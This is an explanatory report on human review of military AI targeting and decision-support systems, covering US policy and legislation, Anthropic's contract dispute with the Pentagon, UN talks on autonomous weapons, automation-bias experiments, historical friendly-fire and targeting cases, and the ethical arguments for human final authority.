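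The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new directive by early December 2026, so the 2023 version remains the only one the public can examine. The update may be late, or the department may have made it without releasing it, as happened with the targeting doctrine. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of modifying the directive, but it doesn't require the notice to be public.

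The memorandum gives some idea of what the update might contain. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A system with a person on the loop could meet that definition. The memorandum doesn't repeat the phrase about appropriate human judgment or require a person to authorise each use of force. It holds commanders accountable at every level, but the obligations it lists in that passage concern civil liberties, free speech and surveillance, not the choice of targets.

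Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to use more autonomous weapons. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to start work by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want to propose a commander to the president by 7 January. Army guidance from October calls for faster fielding of autonomous artillery and reconnaissance systems by fiscal 2028, according to *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (National Law Review). Programme managers are therefore planning before they know which version of the directive will govern these systems.

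### What Congress has required and what it is considering

Congress has so far legislated more about reporting than about the human role. It requires the Pentagon to give notice of changes to the directive and to report each year on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The authorization act for fiscal 2025 states, as US policy, that AI should not undermine the principle that carrying out a presidential order to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action.

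The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal 2027 goes further. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes provisions that would write the directive's standard of human judgment and its review process into law. Under the draft, the systems it covers would need:

- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or stop the system
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
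- records of target selection data and logic
- compliance with the law of armed conflict, treaties and the rules of engagement

The record-keeping requirement would make part of the log from the bridge example compulsory for any system the final definitions cover. The committee would also create a repository of failures and near misses. It would have the Pentagon's test office check that the systems work against an enemy who adapts, although the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

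The House committee's version would mainly require the Pentagon to update its own policy, and would leave it more discretion than the Senate version. The difference matters because the Pentagon can rewrite a directive by itself but would need Congress to change a statute. Liang called final passage of the Senate provisions uncertain.

The Senate draft would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It leaves out the ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in a separate bill. AI could therefore still choose and rank the targets in the options that a president sees, as long as a person made the decision to launch.

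Guidance issued under President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security came closer to covering such advice. It prohibited removing a human from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. The June 2026 memorandum rescinds the Biden memorandum and its associated guidance. It also announces a classified annex, which might contain a replacement.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and limits set by contract

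A supplier can also try to limit military use of its AI through its contract. Anthropic provided Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the military used it in operations against Iran. Anthropic's terms excluded fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

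The Pentagon wanted terms that left such limits to the law. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Pentagon officials said they did not intend to use Claude for either excluded purpose, but that a company could not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards.

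In response, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary could spy on or sabotage military systems. The designation restricts contractors' use of Claude in their work for the department. Liang describes the government's coercive measures against the company as unprecedented. In March, Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. Later that month, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other statute. These were interim rulings, and later decisions may have superseded them.

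The two sides' terms differ most clearly for the drone over the valley. If the drone passed the reviews in Directive 3000.09 and complied with the law of war, using Claude to run it would be a lawful use but would break Anthropic's terms. For decision support, the terms hardly differ. Claude could write the paragraph about the launcher under either set of terms, since an officer approves the strike. Neither specifies how much time or evidence the officer must have.

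The phrase "any lawful use" also gives statutes and treaties more weight than Pentagon policy, because the department can relax a directive on its own. It could then use every vendor's model for whatever the directive newly permits, unless another law forbids it. A limit in a contract survives such a change, but it binds only one product, and the Pentagon can buy another. The supplier may also be unable to see how the military uses its model on a classified network.

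The June memorandum, which doesn't name Anthropic, strengthens the government's position. It directs agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that the military depends on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. A model trained to refuse certain requests might physically prevent some uses, which a clause in a usage policy can't do, so the rule could affect how vendors build models as well as what they write in contracts. It would also bar vendors from changing a model unannounced between a strike and the investigation.

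### Britain, Germany, NATO, China and Russia

Other governments use similar words for the human role but attach different consequences to them. The British defence ministry's 2022 AI policy opposes weapons that operate without meaningful human involvement suited to the context. Its November 2024 directive, JSP 936, covers AI throughout British defence, including decision support, and makes named senior officers responsible for managing the risks. Neither document requires one form of human approval for every use.

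Germany rejects lethal autonomous weapons outside human control. In 2022, Germany, France and several other European states proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating other autonomous weapons. Neither part of the proposal would cover a vehicle list that a German officer approves.

NATO's principles apply to all of the alliance's AI, so they do cover such a list. They include appropriate judgment and care and clear human responsibility, in terms close to the American wording, but they are only political commitments.

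China has called for a ban on some autonomous weapons, but its definition is narrow. A working paper it submitted to the UN talks in 2022 describes an unacceptable weapon as lethal, free of human control throughout its task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to evolve beyond what people expect. A drone that people could switch off would apparently fall outside this definition, even if nobody did so. Russia accepts that people should keep control of weapons but wants each state to choose how, and it considers existing law sufficient.

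In Lima on 16 November 2024, US President Biden and Chinese President Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement isn't a treaty and includes no means of verification. It also covers only that decision, so either country could still use AI to interpret warnings of an attack or to draw up options for a response.

### The UN talks after November 2026

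The main international talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts began working in 2023 on elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Its 2025 drafts describe these as systems that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. Software that proposes targets doesn't fit that description when an officer approves each one.

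Support for an agreement is broad. In October 2026, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a call for negotiations, according to a Red Cross statement quoted by the Turkish broadcaster A News. The convention has fewer members than that, so at least 35 of those states have no say in its decisions. The convention decides by consensus, so one member can block a majority.

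The convention's five-day review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Around 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to a report by the Afghan news agency Khaama Press that drew on Reuters.

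The compromise gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and stressed that a treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. The Stop Killer Robots campaign considered the result weak. States now have an agreed task and deadline, which they lacked before, but opponents of a treaty can still withhold their consent in 2028.

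Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not regulate decision support. The Red Cross, for example, wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A state could comply with such rules by having an officer approve each of the system's proposals, without giving that officer the means to check them.

Texts on military AI in general are more relevant to the officer's situation. The General Assembly opened a separate discussion of the subject in December 2024. The United States had already launched a Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI in 2023, which more than 50 states have endorsed. The declaration expressly covers decision-support systems but is not legally binding. Under it, states should train the people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits and to guard against automation bias,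 the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. It sets no standard for how well officers must perform after training.

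## How well human review works

A reviewing officer is a safeguard only if the officer would stop a wrong recommendation. Measuring this takes two rates, the share of wrong recommendations the officer rejects and the share of correct ones the officer rejects. The second rate is needed because an officer who rejected everything would never approve a mistake but would be useless. No army appears to have published either rate for a system in service, so the evidence comes from experiments and from a few cases that went badly.

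### What a reviewer needs to catch an error

The officer needs time to open the intercept, play the drone clip and consider who else is on the road. Extra time helps little unless the officer also has evidence that hasn't passed through the same software. If the language model left out the patrol's report of a crane lorry, the officer could reread the paragraph for ten minutes and still not find it.

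The officer also has to be competent enough to tell a folded crane arm from a launch rail, and should know the conditions in which this classifier tends to fail.

The officer must also be free to refuse. An officer who rejects a real launcher as a target may have to answer for the rockets it fires an hour later, but can defend approving a wrong proposal by pointing to the score of 0.88. Refusing becomes even harder if the commander counts strikes per shift. An approval gate in the software provides none of these things, because it only checks that an authorised person approved.

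### Seventy-two seconds per recommendation

Public accounts of the Maven Smart System give a rough idea of how much time reviewers have. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* puts the system's capacity at up to 1,000 proposed targets an hour, the same rate Vice Admiral Whitworth gave. The targeting cell in the US exercises had only 20 people, as Breaking Defense (2025) also reported. If 20 reviewers shared 1,000 recommendations an hour, each would receive 50, or one every 72 seconds.

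The result is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different settings. The 20 people in the exercises did the work of a whole targeting cell, not just review. The 1,000 is also more a maximum or an ambition than a measured average, since a Georgetown University report quoted by C4ISRNET describes 1,000 tactical decisions an hour as the "ultimate goal". Still, the calculation shows how quickly staffing needs grow if each check takes longer.

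| Time for each recommendation | Reviewers needed for 1,000 an hour |
|---|---|
| 72 seconds | 20 |
| 3 minutes | 50 |
| 10 minutes | 167 |
| 30 minutes | 500 |

The pace of actual strikes has been much lower. CSIS also puts the first day's total in the war with Iran at more than 1,000 targets, or about 42 an hour. At that rate, 20 reviewers would have nearly half an hour for each target. But this average leaves out the proposals reviewers rejected, and it can hide a target that hardly anyone examined, as may have happened with the school in Minab.

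### Nine thousand people and an aircraft to identify

The largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed about 1,000 adults from the general public in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they completed ten more, with seven or ten seconds in each to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

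In most rounds, participants gave an answer and then received advice, which they could follow or ignore. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. They made the advice right or wrong at random.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, and the results fit. They combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one score. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with somewhat higher scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest.

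This curve measures reliance on AI, not mistakes. The 25% includes cases where a participant used the advice well, switching from a wrong answer to a right one. The upper end of the curve also depends on few people, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. People changed their answers about 3 to 4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which may matter more for a busy headquarters than the curve does.

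### Cadets and Israeli personnel

People can also err in the other direction, rejecting an algorithm's advice even when there is good reason to follow it. This tendency is called algorithm aversion. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested for both tendencies by giving the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university.

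The analysis covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice. Across all of these rounds, including those with correct advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% and the public in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, according to the researchers' statistical model.

Both groups seemed to reject correct advice much more often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of the rounds, but these figures probably overstate their distrust. The paper describes the analysis as covering cases where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. However, it counts 516 rounds, which is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and about 44% of those rounds included advice, which gives roughly 520). The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet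 and the AI agreed from the start, so a cadet who was right and kept the answer would count as having rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the algorithm.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the cadets' better judgement, but they can't prove it, because the public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets were already better at identifying aircraft.

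*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, is a larger study of Israeli military personnel that used a realistic copy of a targeting system. It reports two experiments with 2,015 participants, according to the abstract reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The difference was greatest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

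This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically obey a computer. It is weaker evidence that they catch its mistakes, because soldiers who are generally reluctant to approve AI-supported strikes would reject correct recommendations as well as wrong ones. Losing that reluctance is an improvement only if the extra trust in the system is justified.

In a third experiment, the AI made no detectable difference. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed short films to 81 Australian trainee officers, who controlled a simulated gun with a mouse. The trainees could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some films had labels that imitated image-recognition software, and some labels were wrong.

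Neither correct nor incorrect labels significantly changed how often the trainees decided correctly. That isn't reassuring, because the trainees needed help. In one set of films, a person came out of a cabin carrying either a rifle or a camera. The published estimates imply that trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time when the person carried a rifle but only about 30% when the person carried a camera. They usually shot the person with the camera, and a correct label didn't reliably stop them. The researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels. With only 81 participants, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

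Studies of more senior officers have measured attitudes instead of performance. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to rate their trust in imaginary AI systems. They trusted fully autonomous systems least and preferred those that left people some control. Officers who prefer human control can still miss errors, for example during a long night shift.

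### Why caution in a survey may not last through a shift

Unlike a targeting staff in its routine work, participants in the aircraft experiments committed to an answer before they saw the advice. At the bridge, the officer sees the label "launcher" first and may then look at the picture with that word in mind. The experiments also lasted minutes, so participants had no chance to get used to a system that had been right all week.

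Familiarity with a good system can make human review worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with software that is constantly accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. A better classifier may therefore make fewer mistakes but also leave the officer less watchful, and an army would have to measure both effects to know the net result.

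Wrong suggestions can mislead specialists too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast X-rays with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80% to 20%. Reading X-rays is very different from approving strikes, but these were professionals doing their usual task, so the result is a serious counterweight to the military surveys.

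Adding a person to a machine doesn't guarantee a better decision. Lushenko cites *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analysed 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The result depended on who was stronger:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
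| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People were good enough at the bird task to know when to follow the AI, but on the reviews they too often overruled it when it was right. By analogy, an officer who knows military vehicles well might improve on the bridge classifier, while one who can't tell the two lorries apart in a blurred image would probably make the result worse. The officer may still be needed for the judgement about civilians on the road, which the classifier doesn't make.

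### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The system also received no valid reply from the aircraft's identification equipment. The Patriot crew fired, killing both men on board.

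The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry shows that the crew's approval was worth little as a check. They had about one minute to decide. Their battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown a friendly aircraft returning. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

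On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes how the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Officers ordered the launchers to be ready. Because the battery was in automatic mode, that order in effect authorised the shot, and the battery fired without a separate decision from them.

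Horowitz and Kahn describe the two shootdowns as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of relying on automatic settings. This explains the shootdowns better than crew inattention does. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did roughly what the army had trained them to do, and a more sceptical operator would still have had only a minute to decide and no second source to check.

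Distrusting the computer can be just as deadly. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected this identification. The Navy's inquiry made the narrower finding that the recorded data showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian-type code, while crew members reported a descending fighter. On either account, the ship's computers had more accurate information than the crew acted on.

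### Gospel and Lavender: twenty seconds or a full examination

The best-known dispute about human review concerns Gospel and Lavender, which Israel used in Gaza to propose buildings and people as targets. The Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* reported in April 2024 that Lavender rated people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group and marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants.

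The magazine based its account on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval. The officers said the main check was whether the person was a man. The army had reportedly approved this use of Lavender after staff examined a sample of several hundred people and found the system right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 were wrongly identified, and checking each person's sex would have removed hardly any of the men among them.

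An analyst who spent 20 seconds on each name could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At half an hour per name, the review would take around nine years. How long an army allows for each review therefore depends mostly on how many people it wants to be able to target.

The Israeli army denied the account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently examine each target and confirm that it meets the legal definitions. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE states as a founding principle that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force.

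Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They cite a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation to argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. But that investigation also reported that, at the start of the war, the army had cut the number of pieces of human intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. If so, the problem lay more in the rules analysts followed than in their psychology.

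The army's denial describes what analysts must do, and the officers described what they did, so the two accounts are partly compatible. Logs showing which files each analyst opened and for how long could settle much of the dispute, but the army hasn't published any. *Black Box Warfare* can't settle it, because its participants read a few scenarios in a study rather than working through dozens of names a day in the weeks after the attack of 7 October 2023.

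### Review under fire in Ukraine

Ukraine has used targeting software for years, but the public evidence is mostly about speed and scale. Kahn and colleagues name three systems, Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, that combine battlefield data and use them to make recommendations. Ukraine's defence ministry has said that another program, Avengers, detects about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, or around 71 an hour. The ministry hasn't said how many of those detections people checked or rejected. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2025), which examines Ukraine alongside Project Maven and Israel's war with Hamas, warns that greater speed and scale bring risks in how people interact with such systems.

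The use of small attack drones is better documented. Jamming often cuts the radio link in the last few hundred metres, so some drones let the pilot lock onto a target and then steer themselves. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that this raised the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. But human review ends when the pilot locks on. If a civilian car pulls up beside the target five seconds later, the pilot may be unable to see it or call off the attack.

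Ukraine reviews strikes afterwards. Units upload video of their hits, staff away from the front check it, and the units earn points they can exchange for equipment. These checks could show how often a unit hit what it claimed to have hit. But the scheme rewards attacks, which could make a doubtful target harder to refuse. It also doesn't show how many bad proposals people stopped.

### Showing sources and uncertainty

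In *Black Box Warfare*, detailed information removed the participants' preference for human intelligence and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluation. The West Point cadets' response to test history is consistent with this. Both results support showing the officer where a claim comes from and how the classifier has performed in similar conditions.

Explanations can also backfire. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that people and AI together did better than either alone on some tasks. Explanations did not add to this gain, but they made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite research with a similar warning about explanations that are too simple or too demanding. The original message and its age would probably help the officer more than three fluent sentences in favour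 of "launcher".

### Asking for the reviewer's judgement first

The software could show an officer a vehicle without the classifier's label, ask what it is, and only then reveal the label. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar designs with about 200 people who had to choose healthier ingredients for meals. The designs reduced over-reliance on the AI more than ordinary explanations did. Participants liked them less, though, so a unit that chooses its interface by user satisfaction may well choose a less effective one.

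Asking first can't reveal a launcher that the classifier never put on the screen.

### Seeding known errors

A unit can test its reviewers by secretly adding wrong recommendations and counting how many they reject. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Wrong recommendations from a good system are also rare, so reviewers are likely to miss a larger share of them than if they were common.

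A reviewer who sees one planted error an hour will see 40 in five eight-hour shifts. If the reviewer catches 32 of them, the true catch rate probably lies between 65% and 90%, which is imprecise but much better than no estimate. The software must block every planted target from reaching a weapon, even after someone approves it. The errors must also resemble real ones, such as a crane lorry marked as a target because of a misleading intercept, since an absurd error would test only whether the reviewer was paying attention. No public trial has shown that planting errors improves decisions on targets.

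### Limits on volume

A commander can cap the number of recommendations that each reviewer handles. If each review took ten minutes, 20 reviewers could handle 120 recommendations an hour, so 880 of Maven's possible 1,000 would have to wait or be dropped. Little direct evidence supports a cap, but the Patriot inquiry and the harder rounds in Horowitz and Kahn's survey suggest that people rely more on the machine when the task is difficult or rushed.

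Shereshevsky offers another reason for limits. The law permits attacks on military targets but doesn't require an army to attack all of them, and in the past armies often couldn't. He compares a staff that might find 100 lawful targets in a year with a system that could generate 50 a day. Even perfect review of each target's legality would then allow much more destruction. He proposes, among other things, permitting AI-assisted strikes that endanger civilians only against high-value targets, though he admits defining these would be hard. A cap would also need an exception for troops under fire, and commanders would be tempted to use it widely.

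### Second reviewers for grave cases

If one reviewer misses one wrong recommendation in five, adding a second who errs independently would reduce the misses to one in 25. But if both read the same distorted paragraph, the second may catch almost none of the errors the first missed. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared individuals with two-person crews in simulated flights. The crews were just as likely as individuals to follow wrong automated instructions and to overlook problems that the automation failed to report.

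A second reviewer therefore needs different evidence, and ideally shouldn't know the first one's answer. In the bridge case, the second reviewer could be an analyst who receives only the drone film and patrol reports. A second review doubles the work, so a staff might reserve it for strikes near schools or homes. But the system would need correct records to recognise those cases, and a strike near a school listed as a military building might not get the second review.

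### Training and records of mistakes

Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that training people about automation bias led them to follow fewer wrong instructions but didn't help them notice problems when the automation gave no warning. The aircraft experiments tested only the first kind of error, so even the West Point results can't show that cadets would look for a launcher missing from the screen.

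*AI for Military Decision-Making*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends a more permanent arrangement, in which each unit has a responsible-AI officer who teaches colleagues what the system can and can't do and reports incidents to a higher authority. The officer would also document system flaws and users' mistakes, much as the services already do after accidents. Units would share performance data with analysts and testers, who could then check whether the system was still fit for use.

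These are proposals, and CSET offers the accident programmes as a model, not as proof that the same approach works for AI. The proposals would address a weakness of one-off courses, which can't prepare staff for a classifier that changes every month. Their success would depend heavily on whether officers could report a bad approval without ending their careers.

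## The arguments for and against human final authority

An army might question whether to require human reviewers if they sometimes approve wrong recommendations. People defend and oppose human final authority for several separate reasons, which don't all support the same rule.

Most of the arguments come from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, explicitly excludes decision-support software. The arguments still matter for the officer at the bridge, because a 55-second approval based on a summary may lack whatever makes human control valuable.

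### Judgements that depend on context

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that people have to make the legal judgements about whether a target is a military objective and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. These judgements depend on circumstances that nobody can fully reduce to a formula, whereas an autonomous weapon strikes whatever matches a general profile, such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle.

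To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look like one about to raise it. A civilian lorry that an army borrows to carry troops is a lawful target only while it serves that purpose. The ICRC groups the lorry with a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. A real launcher is a military objective by its nature, but the bridge becomes one only because of what the enemy plans to do with it.

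A supporter of autonomous weapons can accept all this and propose using them only against tanks, radars and warships in places without civilians. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, a prominent critic of these weapons, reviews the usual objections in *Robots and Respect* (2016) and concedes that none of them rules out such constrained uses. The ICRC's proposal would also allow these uses if their area and duration were limited and a person could intervene.

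Under the argument from context, a person must judge whether every possible strike is lawful, but can sometimes do so before switching the weapon on. The argument is weaker where it relies on the limits of current technology. Sharkey (2009) wrote that no AI system could tell combatants from innocent people, but that claim was about the sensors and software of the time. A person also needs the context, and an officer looking at a cropped image may not have it.

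### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that some weapons would leave nobody to answer for a death:

1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. When a truly autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, its programmers, its commander and the machine itself all lack the kind of responsibility required.
3. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon.

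He defends the first premise as the minimum respect owed to the enemy, arguing that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who decided on the killing and why.

Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by an AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He argues that it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned the buyer of this risk, or to blame them for what the machine learns from experience, which they can neither predict nor control. He compares them to parents whose children have left home. The commander took a risk, as when firing artillery that may miss, but the more the machine chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the commander for its choices. Punishing the machine, he argues, makes no sense unless it can suffer. He sees a similar gap in responsibility with child soldiers, who make enough choices to escape their commanders'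 control but are too young to bear the blame.

One reply is that no such machine exists. Arkin, an American roboticist, uses "autonomy" to mean only that a machine can designate and engage a target without further human intervention after receiving its task, not that it has free will or moral agency. Such a machine is closer to artillery, and Sparrow accepts that commanders are responsible for artillery. He also placed the autonomous weapons of 2007 in that category. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further. It calls the responsibility-gap argument flawed and denies that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle.

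Armies usually make the commander who activates an autonomous weapon responsible for its use. According to the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), this partly settles the legal question but leaves open whether a commander who didn't know how the weapon would behave could be criminally accountable.

Sparrow himself points out that a final human approval doesn't necessarily close the responsibility gap. He describes a fighter pilot whose software turns radar data into icons marking other aircraft as friend or foe. If an icon is wrong and the pilot fires, Sparrow doubts that the pilot is clearly responsible. The officer at the bridge depends on the language model's paragraph in the same way. It is reasonable to blame the officer for not opening the intercept, but not for missing a patrol report that the software never showed. Requiring approval makes it easy to find someone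 to blame after a bad strike, but that person may not be the one who could have prevented it.

### Dignity and the way a person dies

The dignity argument is that the way someone is killed matters, as well as the death itself, and that a killing respects a person's dignity only if another human being has considered whether to do it. A machine can't consider this, so on this view leaving the decision to it wrongs even a soldier who is a lawful target, however well the machine performs. Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, said that autonomous weapons reduce people to "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons", as quoted in the ICRC's 2018 report. The report adds that a person can hold fire for ethical reasons even when the target is lawful.

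*Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) argues that the supposed moral difference between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones is illusory. A gunner who shells a trench from 20 kilometres away, for instance, doesn't consider each soldier in it. Defenders of the distinction can reply that the gunner at least chose that trench at that time, whereas someone who lays a mine doesn't know who will step on it. Sparrow had already conceded in *Robots and Respect* that the foundations of this kind of argument against autonomous weapons are weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, though he still thinks they are strong enough to justify a ban.

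The harder objection is that if a machine killed fewer civilians, an army that insisted on human decisions would be accepting extra deaths out of concern for how people die. The ICRC's 2018 report responds that claims of lower risk lack supporting evidence and depend on the situation, while the concern about dignity applies everywhere. That is a fair answer for now, but it would not settle the matter if good evidence of lower risk appeared.

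Under the dignity argument, an officer using a decision-support system must do more than click to approve its proposals. Heyns asked for a "sufficient level of deliberate human choice", which an officer who approves 50 proposals an hour without reading the evidence hardly provides.

### Stopping a failing system and slowing a crisis

An enemy will try to hack, deceive and jam a weapon, and the weapon's software may interact with other systems in ways that nobody foresaw. The ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict for these reasons. If a person can notice a failure and stop the system before it does more harm, an army should keep that person in place.

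The second premise is the weak one. According to the ICRC's 2018 report, a supervisor may need continuous awareness of the situation, a two-way link to the weapon and enough time to act. The report cites an airliner that crashed after its autopilot failed because the pilot who took over didn't understand the situation well enough to respond correctly. It also cites "flash crashes" in financial markets, which automated trading systems caused too quickly for the traders overseeing them to prevent. An enemy who alters a drone's coordinates also alters what the officer sees. Requiring approval for each strike still limits the damage, even if the officer notices nothing, because a corrupted system can attack only as fast as people approve strikes, whereas a supervisor who can only stop the system may act too late to prevent the first several.

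One argument for human final authority is that it could help prevent accidental escalation. If both sides automate their responses, their systems could react to each other and turn a false alarm into an exchange of fire before any leader hears of it. Requiring human approval adds a delay in which someone can question the alarm or call the other side.

A person can also weigh political consequences that don't appear in a target file. An article in War on the Rocks, a US defence publication, describes a commander responsible for scores of coalition deaths who is hiding in a compound and about to leave. A strike would be lawful, but he is in contact with a faction exploring a ceasefire, and the compound is near an important cultural site. British doctrine has a legal adviser say whether the force could strike and a policy adviser say whether it should, but someone still has to choose between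 letting the commander escape and losing the talks.

People don't always calm a crisis. The crew of the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner even though their computers had more accurate information. Delay can also make a crisis worse, because a government whose ship has just sunk will be under great pressure to retaliate. Human approval is most useful where delay does little harm and the decision is political.

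### The speed argument

An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a US national security publication, gives a military argument against strictly requiring human final authority. If a person must make the decision, the whole cycle of observing, deciding and acting runs at human speed, while an adversary may let its machines complete the cycle alone. The side that waits for a person could then lose, so in some contests the human step is too great a risk.

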